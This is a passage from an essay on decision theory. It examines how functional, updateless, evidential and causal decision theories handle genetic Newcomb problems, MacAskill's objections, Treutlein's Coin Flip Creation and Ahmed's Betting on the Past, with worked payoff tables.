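If S is "lacks the two-boxing gene", this is the genetic Newcomb problem, and the intermediary is Oesterheld's predictor, who reads DNA and fills the box. If there is no good reason for FDT to distinguish MacAskill's cases, there is also none for it to treat the genetic problem differently from the smoking lesion or from Newcomb's original problem.

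Dai's argument about how the predictor selects a gene suggests that we should look at whether the process that fixes the payoff responds to how people like her choose, not at whether an agent is present. Either condition can hold without the other.

| What fills the box | Is an agent involved? | Does it respond to how people like her choose? | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| S releases the money directly | No | No | Two-box |
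| A clerk has a standing order to fill the box for anyone with S | Yes | No | Two-box |
| A machine counts what people with S have chosen and fills the box if most one-boxed | No | Yes, if enough of them share her procedure | One-box |
| Somebody works out what a person with S will conclude | Yes | Yes | One-box |

MacAskill's intermediary "sees that S will cause" the agent to one-box, which fits both the clerk and the person who works out what the agent will conclude. Adding the clerk to the original case should change nothing, and nothing in FDT implies otherwise. If the clerk, who is already an agent, later starts to work out what people with S will conclude, the right choice changes because the rule for filling the box has changed.

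Responsiveness also comes in degrees. Let d be the increase in the chance of a full box if people like the agent one-box rather than two-box. The threshold is again 0.001. At d = 0.0009 two-boxing is worth $100 more, and at d = 0.0011 one-boxing is worth $100 more. Her choice switches at the threshold, but the two options are worth almost the same near it.

Demski makes the same point more generally. Anyone who maximises expected utility prefers an act worth 1 to an act worth 0.999, and a tiny change can reverse the preference. This applies to CDT as well. If a coin determines which of two causal structures an agent faces, and her evidence is the same under both, then a slight change in the coin's bias can change CDT's recommendation but not EDT's. Demski concludes that MacAskill's real complaint cannot be about discontinuity.

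This answers the objection only if d itself changes gradually along the series. Suppose instead that dependence is all or nothing, like an arrow that a graph either includes or omits, and that the agent knows exactly which case she is in. At some step d would then jump from zero to nearly 1, and one-boxing would go from costing her $1,000 to gaining her almost $1,000,000. Such a jump can have a good explanation. In the invented population of 1,000, the predictor switches to gene U as soon as U's carriers outnumber K's among the two-boxers, so the count explains the switch. An FDT agent who sees a jump somewhere in MacAskill's series owes a similar explanation, and it isn't enough to say that the intermediary has now become a predictor.

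A gradual change is easy to describe when intermediaries understand their task imperfectly, because d rises the more often they follow the agent's reasoning instead of the standing order.

The criterion also shows that the disputed part of the dependence in Dai's version of the genetic problem is the link between the agent's choice and the participants' choices. No experiment on the predictor reveals whether this link exists. The rest of the dependence, from the participants' choices to the contents of the box, is ordinary causation, which a researcher could test by feeding the predictor altered data.

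### Calculators with reversed signs

MacAskill's third objection is about that link. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country. The two are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the mark also means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign, which is a different procedure. If the mark means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same procedure in different notation.

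He thinks nothing in the machines themselves settles which description is right. They are two physical processes, and what they compute depends on how people read them. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor that simulates her. FDT would then recommend one-boxing on one reading of the simulation and two-boxing on another, and no fact would settle which reading is right.

On most philosophical accounts, a physical process carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's steps, and many such mappings usually exist. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match an agent's procedure under one of them. If the agent then supposed that her procedure returned a different output, she would also have to suppose a different economy and weigh consequences unrelated to the boxes.

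The reversed signs alone are not much of a problem for a criterion based on responsiveness. Suppose a predictor prints "2" when it expects one-boxing and "1" when it expects two-boxing. We can dispute what the printout means, but our interpretation doesn't affect whether the box contains $1,000,000. If the box would be full given one output of the agent's procedure and empty given the other, she can decide without settling that dispute.

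But the criterion refers to "people like her", which raises the same difficulty again. Suppose that 240 of the 300 carriers of gene U follow the same rule: one-box if the estimated expected gain exceeds $1,000. All 240 arrive at the same estimate, but only 60 of them calculate it as the agent does. If her procedure is just the rule, with the estimate as an input, 240 carriers share it. If her procedure also includes the calculation, only 60 do. The predictor checks U only if more than 200 carriers two-box. Suppose that the carriers who don't share her procedure all one-box. Then she should one-box if 240 carriers count as sharing her procedure, but two-box if only 60 do.

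Every physical fact about the study is the same under both descriptions. The selection rule determines how many matching choices she needs, but not which choices match, so it answers the objection about inserted agents much better than the one about calculators.

Demski responds that he needs facts about computation anyway, both for anthropic problems and for questions about minds. If no fact settles what a brain computes, it is hard to hold that suffering depends on what the brain computes. This argument will persuade people who already believe that minds are computations, but MacAskill can reject that view. Demski also agrees that a satisfactory account should not allow nearly every system to run nearly every computation, and calls this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

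He also suggests that we could treat logical dependence as subjective, as Bayesians treat prior probabilities. Two people with the same evidence could then disagree about how many carriers would choose as they do, without either being mistaken. He admits that the added indeterminacy is a drawback. It is a large drawback in the example of the 300 carriers, because the two descriptions lead to different recommendations with about $1,000,000 at stake.

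Demski had also argued that CDT faces the same problem, because physics is mathematics and so supposing any different physical event means supposing different mathematics. A commenter pointed out that one can define a causal change by resetting a system's state and letting it run on under its usual rules, without altering any mathematical truth. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. He still doubts that causal structure is always the easier kind to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy may find it simpler to infer that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers.

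### Modal UDT

To show that logical dependence can be made precise, Demski points to modal UDT, a version of the proof-based agents described earlier. It uses provability logic, which is a formal language for statements about what can be proved. The agent and its world are both formulas, and the agent's formula may refer to what can be proved about itself. It chooses as follows:

1. List the possible payoffs from highest to lowest.
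2. For each payoff in turn, and for each act, check whether there is a proof that the act would bring that payoff.
3. Take the first act for which there is such a proof. If there is none, take a default act.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent first looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000. Nobody gets that much by two-boxing, so a proof that two-boxing pays it could only come from a proof that the agent won't two-box. But the agent would two-box if it found a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so a system that proves only truths can't contain one. The same reasoning rules out a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent then looks for a proof that some action pays $1,000,000, finds one for one-boxing, and one-boxes.

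The population of 1,000 also fits this model, with the choices of the 300 UDT agents written as copies of the agent's formula and the predictor written as a rule that counts two-boxers. The agent can then prove the payoffs already worked out for this population, and it one-boxes. With only 150 UDT agents, it can prove immediately that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so it two-boxes. The calculation is the same whether or not the predictor is an agent.

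The model also covers a participant whose formula provably returns the opposite of the agent's answer. The agent can work out what follows for that participant too, without having to decide whether two formulas are "the same procedure".

Modal UDT has two large limitations. First, like the earlier proof-based agents, it needs exact payoffs, so it falls back on its default act when the predictor is imperfect. Second, whoever writes the formulas has to decide beforehand which participants to represent as copies. In the example of the rule and the estimate, one modeller would write 240 copies and another would write 60. Modal UDT shows that logical dependence is coherent once we have a mathematical description of the world, but MacAskill asked how to get that description from the physical world.

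In a separate comment on the critique, Demski says that FDT was meant to name a family of theories and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. He considers UDT the more concrete version. This is a fair reason not to expect one formula from FDT, but critics then have to look elsewhere for a theory definite enough to test.

### The 2026 exchange

The charge that FDT is underspecified came up again in June 2026 in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. The post argues that FDT gives no definite recommendation in almost any case. Suppose a predictor's algorithm is reliable but not identical to the agent's. To apply FDT, we have to know what the predictor's algorithm would return in an impossible world where the agent's returned something else, and the blogger sees no fact that could settle this. A footnote in the Substack version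 exempts algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated. The post also reports that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. It originally counted Levinstein, who co-wrote a paper defending the theory, as one who did, but he turned out not to hold it.

Bentham's Bulldog considers a repair to the theory in which the agent asks what she would expect on learning that her algorithm returns a certain act. But this is the evidential theory over policies, which one-boxes even against a fixed gene. A narrower repair has her consider only what she would learn about other algorithms. The blogger's counterexample is a program that checks people for a lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Abstaining would be evidence that the program had not harmed her, so the narrower repair still tells her to abstain.

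The responsiveness criterion avoids that result. The program acts on the lesion without regard to what people with the lesion choose, so a policy of abstaining protects nobody. But Bentham's Bulldog also asks what makes two algorithms similar enough for one to bear on the other, if neither correlated outputs nor irrelevant resemblances may count, and the criterion provides no answer.

In the same post, the blogger argues against treating genes and simulations differently. An opaque box holds $3,000 or nothing, and another box holds $1,000. One predictor checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time, and another simulates the agent. The simulation is also right 99.9% of the time, and it errs on exactly the people whose choice doesn't match their gene, so the two predictors always agree. According to the blogger, FDT two-boxes against the gene test and one-boxes against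 the simulation, which is absurd if the predictions never differ. The blogger also imagines a case where both predictors send a signal and the first to arrive determines what goes in the opaque box, and argues that it surely doesn't matter which one arrives first.

Several people replied that FDT two-boxes in both cases, because the simulation's forecast follows the gene whatever the person does. If a carrier of the gene one-boxes, her choice doesn't match her gene, so by stipulation the simulation gets her wrong and still forecasts two-boxing.

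They are right if the stipulation holds for every choice she might make. It could also be only a record of what has happened so far. In that case a genuine simulation would have returned something else if her procedure had, and the gene test would not. FDT then values one-boxing against the simulation at $2,997 and two-boxing at $1,003, but still two-boxes against the gene test. If h is the probability that the simulation's signal arrives first, she should one-box when

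h × 0.998 × $3,000 > $1,000,

which means when h is above about 33.4%. So on this reading FDT does care which signal wins, even though the two have always agreed. Its defenders can say that past agreement doesn't show what either predictor would have done if she had reasoned differently. Anyone who finds the blogger's principle obvious will count this against the theory. The section containing the argument is missing from the Substack version, although the summary there still lists the objection.

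A longer reply in July 2026 proposed a "pragmatic" FDT that doesn't define when two algorithms are the same. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes elsewhere whose inputs and outputs match her own after some relabelling, and works out which policy would be best if such a process followed it too. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and departs from CDT only if doing so raises her expected winnings. MacAskill's calculators match, because adding or removing a minus sign turns one into the other. A match with the US economy would count only if somebody could find it and profit from it, which nobody has done.

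This version two-boxes when the predictor checks a fixed gene, because no relabelling makes a person's genes follow her decisions. It also two-boxes when the predictor goes by nationality. The reply adds that once Scots realise this, they will all take both boxes and do best of all, since the predictor expects them to one-box. But that lasts only while the predictor relies on old statistics. If it updates its figures, it will find that Scots now two-box and stop filling their boxes, and each will get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The pragmatic agent can work this out, because her reasoning matches that of other Scots, or of the participants in Dai's study, and she can profit from the match when the predictor counts their choices.

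The reply accepts MacAskill's claim that FDT's verdict switches along a series of predictors, and adds that it can switch more than once. The agent two-boxes against a predictor that knows only her nationality and one-boxes against a good simulator. If she becomes able to tell whether she is inside the simulation, her best policy is to one-box inside it and two-box outside it. Each switch reflects a change in whether she can exploit a match.

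How to recognise a match remains partly open. One commenter on the June post pointed out that no general method can determine whether two programs compute the same function, and that programs which do may still differ in speed or in how they handle errors. Another replied that we can often prove that particular programs compute the same function, as with two methods of sorting a list. A third described twin programs written in two languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. Each twin can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, and therefore that the other will cooperate if it cooperates itself. A commenter on the Substack version recommends the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation, which requires two systems to match in their internal parts as well as their outputs. This requirement makes accidental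 matches with an economy very unlikely, but it would also exclude most pairs of human reasoners.

These proposals work best for exact copies and for programs that somebody can inspect. Participants in a genetic study are neither, since they agree with the agent on only some questions and neither she nor the researchers can inspect their decision procedures. The pragmatic agent therefore has to estimate from their behaviour how likely they are to match her, and there is still no agreed answer to the June post's question of what makes two procedures similar enough.

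## When a coin or gene fixes the choice itself

Dai could argue for one-boxing because Oesterheld left open how the gene came to be correlated with two-boxing. In *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017), Johannes Treutlein tried to remove this ambiguity by replacing the gene with a coin that the predictor tosses before the agent exists, so there is no study whose results could depend on the agent's policy. He wanted a case in which evidential decision theory gives the right answer, while causal decision theory and the theories based on logical correlation give the wrong one.

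### The Coin Flip Creation

The predictor, which never errs and never lies, tells the agent that it created her. On the day it created her, it tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed heads, it made her so that she would one-box in this problem, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it landed tails, it made her so that she would two-box, and left the box empty. She does not know how the predictor ensured her choice. It may have given her EDT or CDT, or added a single fixed rule to an otherwise ordinary human brain.

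| | Heads, box full | Tails, box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Never happens |
| Two-box | Never happens | $1,000 |

An evidentialist treats one-boxing as certain proof of heads, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes. Treutlein adds that an imperfect correlation also suffices if it is high enough, and with these payoffs the threshold is again 50.05%. The tickle defence doesn't change her choice when the correlation is perfect, because as long as what she notices about herself leaves both acts possible, one-boxing still guarantees a full box and two-boxing an empty one.

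A causalist thinks the coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, whatever she does. Her expected payoff is then $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing. Treutlein expects timeless decision theory to recommend two-boxing too. A coin does not carry out anyone's decision procedure, and being unsure how it landed is different from being unsure what one's own procedure will return.

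Neither causal figure matches what these agents win on average. Half of them get $1,000,000 and half get $1,000, for an average of $500,500. The causalist's $501,000 includes a 50% chance of $1,001,000, which nobody receives. Treutlein argued in the comments that CDT pairs acts with states of the world in which the agent would not perform them, whereas EDT compares complete histories that could each occur.

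A commenter replied that every decision theory supposes the agent could take any of the available acts, so the point favours no theory over another. A thermostat works deterministically and still affects the temperature of a room. Treutlein conceded that his argument was probably weak. It still has some force against the causalist's usual comparison, because two of the four outcomes in that comparison cannot happen here.

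### Which worlds contain the agent?

Treutlein was unsure what UDT recommends, but presumed that it two-boxes. No policy affects the coin, so averaging over heads and tails gives the same $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Keeping the agent's prior probabilities doesn't change this, since before the toss she had an even chance of becoming either kind of agent.

He supports this reading with a passage about the smoking lesion by the forum writer AlephNeil. AlephNeil reasons that if the lesion makes people smoke without changing their preferences, it has in effect written part of their code before they have any control over it. UDT would "wipe the slate clean" and work out what code would be best, so it ignores the correlation between the lesion and smoking. Treutlein thinks ignoring the correlation is a mistake. An agent who rewrites her own code does so because of how the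 predictor made her, and the rewriting can itself be correlated with the coin. If she ends up two-boxing, then by definition her box is empty.

One commenter disagreed and expected UDT to one-box, because a proof-based agent that wants money for itself can prove from the description that one-boxing implies a full box.

The two readings differ over which worlds the agent's procedure runs in. A procedure returns the same output on the same input however a coin lands. If the agent's procedure ran in both the heads world and the tails world, she would make the same choice in both, and the predictor would have created the wrong kind of agent in one of them. A predictor that never fails must therefore have put different procedures in the two worlds. Treutlein's figures of $500,000 and $501,000 depend on the agent's procedure running in both, so they don't fit the story.

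Vladimir Nesov, who also commented on the post, based his own reading on this. He pictures a UDT agent as an abstract process that nothing in any world can interrupt. A world can contain an instance of the process by running its program, or depend on it indirectly by containing something that reasons about it. In an ordinary problem, the agent identifies the events it controls, then selects a strategy and carries it out. In the Coin Flip Creation, however, which events it controls depends on the strategy it selects.

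An agent who one-boxes never reaches the boxes in the tails world, because the predictor arranges for a different agent to be there, and an agent who two-boxes is missing from the heads world for the same reason. Her choice therefore determines which world she is in, although it doesn't affect the coin. If she wants money, she should prefer the world with the $1,000,000. Nesov assumes that she cannot randomise, or that the predictor punishes her for it.

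He compares this with Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent can influence the forecast only if it keeps its reasoning simple enough for the weaker predictor to follow. In both problems, how an agent decides affects where its decision has an effect.

### Caring about one world or both

Suppose the agent counts a world without her as worth nothing to her. The inhabiting argument then gives these values:

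| Policy | Heads world | Tails world | Her own average | Average over both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | She gets $1,000,000 | Another agent gets $1,000 | $500,000 | $500,500 |
| Two-box | Another agent gets $1,000,000 | She gets $1,000 | $500 | $500,500 |

An agent who cares only about her own winnings one-boxes. An agent who cares equally about whoever is in either world is indifferent, because whatever she does, somebody gets $1,000,000 after heads and somebody gets $1,000 after tails.

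Treutlein also concludes that the agent should be indifferent, by supposing that the coin is a quantum device that produces equal numbers of heads worlds and tails worlds. The agents in the two groups always make opposite choices, so an agent who cares about all of them can only affect which group she is in. Treutlein accepted two points from the commenter who gave the proof-based argument, that the number of worlds is irrelevant to UDT and that calling these agents copies is misleading because the predictor makes them different.

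The indifference is fragile. Treutlein and Nesov both note that the other agent may make worse use of the money. If she values a dollar in its hands at a fraction f of a dollar in her own, one-boxing is better by

$499,500 × (1 − f).

At f = 99%, one-boxing is worth $4,995 more than two-boxing. A causalist who cares equally about both worlds still prefers two-boxing, because she holds the coin fixed and believes that two-boxing adds $1,000 to whichever world she is in.

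Nesov also considers an agent who learns how the coin landed before she chooses. He recommends that she follow the coin, one-boxing after heads and two-boxing after tails, because an agent with this policy can be in both worlds. Her own average is then $500,500, compared with $500,000 if she always one-boxes. As he says, the amounts in the boxes don't matter, as long as she would rather have them than be absent.

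Nesov's advice depends on counting the worlds that don't contain her. If she averaged only over the worlds that do, always one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000, and she would reject the advice. She would then make the same mistake as the gum-chewer's descendant who considers only the people who survived.

The self-interested verdict also depends on what she means by "herself". If she identifies with her decision procedure, the agent in the other world is somebody else. But she might identify with the person the predictor was going to create that day, whichever procedure it installed. That person gets $1,000,000 after heads and $1,000 after tails, so her policy makes no difference to the average. Most people would expect to survive a change of mind about decision theory, so it is hard to see why a human should care about her procedure's winnings in particular.

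### Adding a simulation

In Treutlein's second version, the predictor tosses the coin and creates the agent as before. It then simulates her decision and fills the opaque box only if the simulation one-boxes. Treutlein thinks UDT would probably one-box here, since the contents of the box now depend on a computation of her decision. Yet in both versions the same agents one-box and the same boxes are full. He finds it puzzling that the best decision should change when the correlation between choices and payoffs stays the same.

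The correlation stays the same only because the predictor always makes the agent it intends to. Suppose it fails 1% of the time because of a fault in the agent's program that the simulation reproduces. Among 2,000 agents, half of them created after heads, the outcomes would be as follows.

| | Original version | Version with a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 990 one-box after heads | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
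| 10 two-box after heads | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| 990 two-box after tails | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 one-box after tails | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The simulation changes what happens to the 20 misfits. Without misfits, the two versions have the same record but still differ in what would have happened to an agent who chose against her coin. That difference matters to a follower of FDT but not to an evidentialist. MacAskill's objection about inserting an intermediary between a lesion and its effect relies on the same contrast.

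Treutlein's puzzle is an objection to UDT only if UDT two-boxes in the original version. A self-interested agent one-boxes in both versions on Nesov's reading, and also on the proof-based one.

One critic objected that the predictor would have to solve the halting problem to simulate an arbitrary program. This objection is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, because this predictor designs the agents and can choose programs it knows will halt.

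### Pupils who cannot do what they decide

Another commenter tested the case by imagining three gurus who teach orphans CDT, EDT and logical decision theory, respectively. The predictor creates six orphans, three after heads and three after tails, and gives each guru one from each group. Both of the CDT guru's orphans try to two-box, but the one created after heads finds that she has mysteriously one-boxed. Both of the EDT guru's orphans try to one-box, but the one created after tails ends up with both boxes. The coin also fixes what the third guru's orphans do.

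Each guru's pupils average $500,500, so nobody benefits from having learned EDT. The commenter concludes that the act no longer follows from the decision to perform it, and that the success of the heads children therefore doesn't count in favor of any theory. Another participant remarks that people often decide to work and then waste their time. Such lapses are common, but one that happens to turn out well doesn't count in favor of a decision theory either.

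Treutlein replied that the predictor would not have to stop anyone from doing what they intended. If the gurus changed the children's decision procedures, the correlation would disappear, contrary to the problem's description. To preserve it, the predictor could make the tails children unable to find EDT convincing, so that they would two-box willingly.

The reply makes the story coherent, but it doesn't restore EDT's advantage. Every child who comes to believe in EDT now gets $1,000,000, and every child who comes to believe in CDT gets $1,000, because the coin settled both what they would believe and what they would find in the box. An evidential guru's two pupils still average $500,500, because one of them comes to believe in CDT despite the lessons.

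Treutlein also asked whether the objection would count against Newcomb's own problem. Suppose the predictor made its forecast ten years ago and the agent has studied with a guru since then. She feels free to choose, but a good enough predictor has allowed for the guru. The critic answered that everything depends on what the predictor worked out ten years ago:

| What the predictor worked out | The critic's verdict |
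|---|---|
| What she will do today, lessons included | One-box |
| What she would have done then in the ordinary Newcomb's problem | Two-box |
| What she would have done then in the present problem, with its ten-year delay | One-box |

In the last case she cannot tell whether she is the real agent or the one the predictor is imagining, so the two should choose alike. Treutlein largely agreed with this classification. The Coin Flip Creation is hard to classify this way, because the predictor made sure that her lessons would not matter instead of forecasting what they would lead her to do.

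A defender of FDT objected that two-boxing reveals how the coin landed but does not cause the loss. If the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000, the coin landed tails, and switching to EDT could not have helped because the predictor would have made her a two-boxer anyway. If the coin landed heads, the predictor made her a one-boxer, so she isn't running unmodified FDT. Her decision makes no difference in either case. The objection is right about causation, but it repeats Lewis's charge of managing the news, and evidentialists never claimed that their choice causes the outcome.

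Treutlein admits that an impartial observer would see no decision here, only a predictor forcing somebody to act in one of two ways. He also grants that the case has no direct bearing on which decision theory to build into an AI, because nobody would toss a coin before creating one. But he claims that from the inside, while the agent does not yet know what she will do, the evidence from her act can help her achieve her goals. The example of the gurus' pupils makes that hard to accept, because training people to reason like an evidentialist raises nobody's average, even though from the inside an evidentialist expects to gain $999,000 by one-boxing.

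Some critics refuse to treat the case as a decision problem. One critic pointed out that the predictor cannot put Bob, an imagined agent who always one-boxes, in the problem after tails. On this view, a good test of decision theories should be open to agents with any decision procedure. Newcomb's problem is, because the predictor fills the box for Bob and leaves it empty for an agent who always two-boxes. We can therefore ask which procedure it would be best to have in Newcomb's problem, but in the Coin Flip Creation the coin flip has already settled that question.

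Treutlein answers that physics fixes everyone's choices, just as the predictor fixed hers. Even an agent who knew her whole source code would have to treat her own decision as uncertain while she was making it. But a deterministic agent can still respond to reasons, as a chess program responds to a new position. The predictor's creatures will do what the coin requires regardless of any argument, so one critic doubted that they are agents at all.

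That critic overstates the objection if the predictor works by choosing a suitable decision theory. An agent who follows EDT because of a coin toss still weighs her options, and another commenter thought this was no different from programming an agent in the usual way. The complaint about Bob still holds, however, and Nesov's argument depends on the same feature, since the agent can choose which world to inhabit only because the predictor excludes her procedure from the other one.

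Another critic objected to applying conclusions from thought experiments to medicine. If EDT is correct because it wins against a perfect predictor, then patients should apparently choose treatments by correlations that common causes produce, and ignore what the treatments do. Someone could equally declare two-boxing correct in the medical cases and reject EDT for getting them wrong. The critic asked for proof that EDT would help patients when no predictor was present. To provide it, Treutlein would need to show that his verdict about the coin also applies to a lesion.

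### From the coin to the smoking lesion

*Did EDT get it right all along?* finds no difference between the coin's influence on two-boxing and a gene's influence on smoking. In reply to Nesov, Treutlein asked whether the inhabiting argument therefore implies that a UDT agent should abstain. If she abstained, UDT agents would be more likely to appear in worlds where they lack the gene. He reasoned that no study could otherwise find a correlation between UDT agents' genes and their smoking, since they all make the same choice.

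If the people in the study differed from a UDT agent in decision procedure or information, Treutlein thought the agent would probably smoke, but so would a careful evidentialist. He guessed that UDT, interpreted this way, would act on the same conditional probabilities as EDT and might be equivalent to a version of EDT that doesn't update on its observations. He would have welcomed this, because EDT seems easier to formalize.

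In an invented example, 1,000 people would naturally develop UDT, and half of them have the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to each of them, and the risk of cancer is the usual 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. In 10% of cases where UDT's recommendation conflicts with a person's condition, the condition replaces UDT with some other procedure. So a few people with the lesion will smoke even if UDT recommends abstaining, and a few without it will abstain even if UDT recommends smoking.

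| | UDT recommends abstaining | UDT recommends smoking |
|---|---|---|
| UDT agents without the lesion | 500 | 450 |
| UDT agents with the lesion | 450 | 500 |
| Average for UDT agents | $526,000 | $475,000 |
| Average for all 1,000 people | $500,050 | $500,950 |

As Treutlein suspected, an agent who cares only about people who share her procedure should abstain. This holds whenever the replacement rate is above about 0.2%. But the same 500 people have the lesion under both policies, and the same number get cancer. Abstaining only means that more of the people who get cancer follow some other theory. An agent who cares about people whatever procedure they follow, including herself with a different one, should smoke. The inhabiting argument can make UDT agree with EDT here, but only for an agent with a strange kind of self-interest.

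It also needs the lesion to replace procedures *because of what they recommend*. The predictor in the Coin Flip Creation does this. After heads, it has to make an agent who will one-box, so it must know what a procedure would do before installing it. Treutlein removed the study from the genetic problem but added a predictor that sorts procedures by their outputs. An ordinary lesion that gives people a taste for cigarettes doesn't sort procedures this way, so the rate of replacement is zero and the UDT agent smokes.

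A defender of Treutlein could stipulate that everyone with the lesion smokes, whatever decision procedure they would otherwise have developed. The replacement rate for people with the lesion is then 100%, and the case does resemble the coin. A study could not establish that stipulation, because even if every carrier in it smoked, the reason might be only that none of them had a procedure that recommended abstaining.

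Treutlein blurs this distinction when he extends the argument to a case of Soares's in which radiation from space changes an agent's choice. He assumes that, unless the agent knows more, UDT agents who take the green box appear only in worlds where the radiation has struck them, and concludes that she should take the red one. By the same reasoning, in the earlier case of the $1 and $100 bills, she would treat the statistic about check-ups as a rule about where she can exist and take the $1. But if her procedure takes the $100, it does so in all the worlds without a cosmic ray, and nothing removes it from them. Taking the $1 would therefore lose her $99 in almost every world.

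An EDT agent that chooses policies from the prior can still choose differently from a UDT agent. Suppose the predictor had selected two programs by name, without working out what either would do. It runs the first with a full box if the coin lands heads, and the second with an empty box if it lands tails. The agent can't tell which program she is, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the first one-boxes and a 40% chance that the second does. One-boxing would then be some evidence of heads. The EDT agent values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000, so she one-boxes. When a UDT agent supposes a different output, she doesn't change which program runs after heads and which after tails. The chance of heads stays at 50%, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more to her.

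The disagreement may not last once the agent examines her own reasoning, since she could work out which program she is from what she notices. Treutlein later reported that he had found no formally specified problem on which UDT and EDT differ, except those where updating makes the difference. A UDT researcher had earlier commented on the original post that a sharp conflict with a good argument on EDT's side would be surprising. UDT and EDT do give different verdicts in the case of the two named programs, but that case depends on an agent's vague guesses about programs she has not examined, and neither theory had a complete account of that kind of uncertainty.

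### Ahmed's bet on the past

Treutlein compares his problem with Betting on the Past, which Arif Ahmed published in 2014. In Ahmed's problem, Alice must take one of two bets, and Bob has a slip of paper in his pocket with the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
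| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better in each column. If Alice thinks she can't influence the past, she will reason as causalists usually do and take Bet 1. But in a deterministic world, taking Bet 1 means that the past caused her to take it, so the proposition is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, the proposition is true and she wins $1. As in the Coin Flip Creation, the causalist's comparison includes two outcomes that cannot happen.

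CDT does not obviously have to recommend Bet 1. When Treutlein discussed the case, a commenter pointed out that the proposition concerns what the past state leads to, which Alice can causally influence because it is her own act. To remove this doubt, Treutlein proposed a version in which a perfect predictor wrote down the relevant state of the world a hundred years ago, and Bob settles the bet by reading the note. He thinks CDT would then clearly take Bet 1.

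He also wondered whether a theory based on logical correlation could take Bet 2 if the bet concerned the remote past. Alice's procedure might have existed yesterday, but nobody was carrying it out when the universe began. The commenter answered that the date doesn't matter. A program determines its result without altering its own code, and Alice can likewise determine what the past leads to without altering the past. Her decision never changes the proposition from false to true. A proof-based UDT agent takes Bet 2 because it can prove that Bet 2 wins $1 and Bet 1 loses $1.

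Ahmed's case avoids the main objections to Treutlein's. Any procedure can face the bet, so Bob's namesake who always one-boxes could enter. The gurus' lessons also work, since both of the evidential guru's pupils take Bet 2 and win $1, while both of the causal guru's pupils take Bet 1 and lose $1. Ahmed's case is therefore a much stronger argument against CDT than the Coin Flip Creation, but it doesn't support EDT over UDT, since both recommend Bet 2.

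The two theories differ again if the bet is about a gene. The whole past state of a deterministic world fixes what Alice does, but a gene is a small part of that state and normally leaves both bets open to her. Suppose the proposition is that she carries a certain gene, and that in an earlier study 99% of people who took Bet 2 carried it, compared with 1% of those who took Bet 1. An evidentialist who applies these figures to herself expects to win $0.89 on Bet 2 and lose $0.89 on Bet 1, so she takes Bet 2. But suppose half of the gurus' pupils carry the gene whatever they are taught, and all of them can act on their lessons. Then those who take Bet 2 lose $4.50 on average, and those who take Bet 1 win $4.50.
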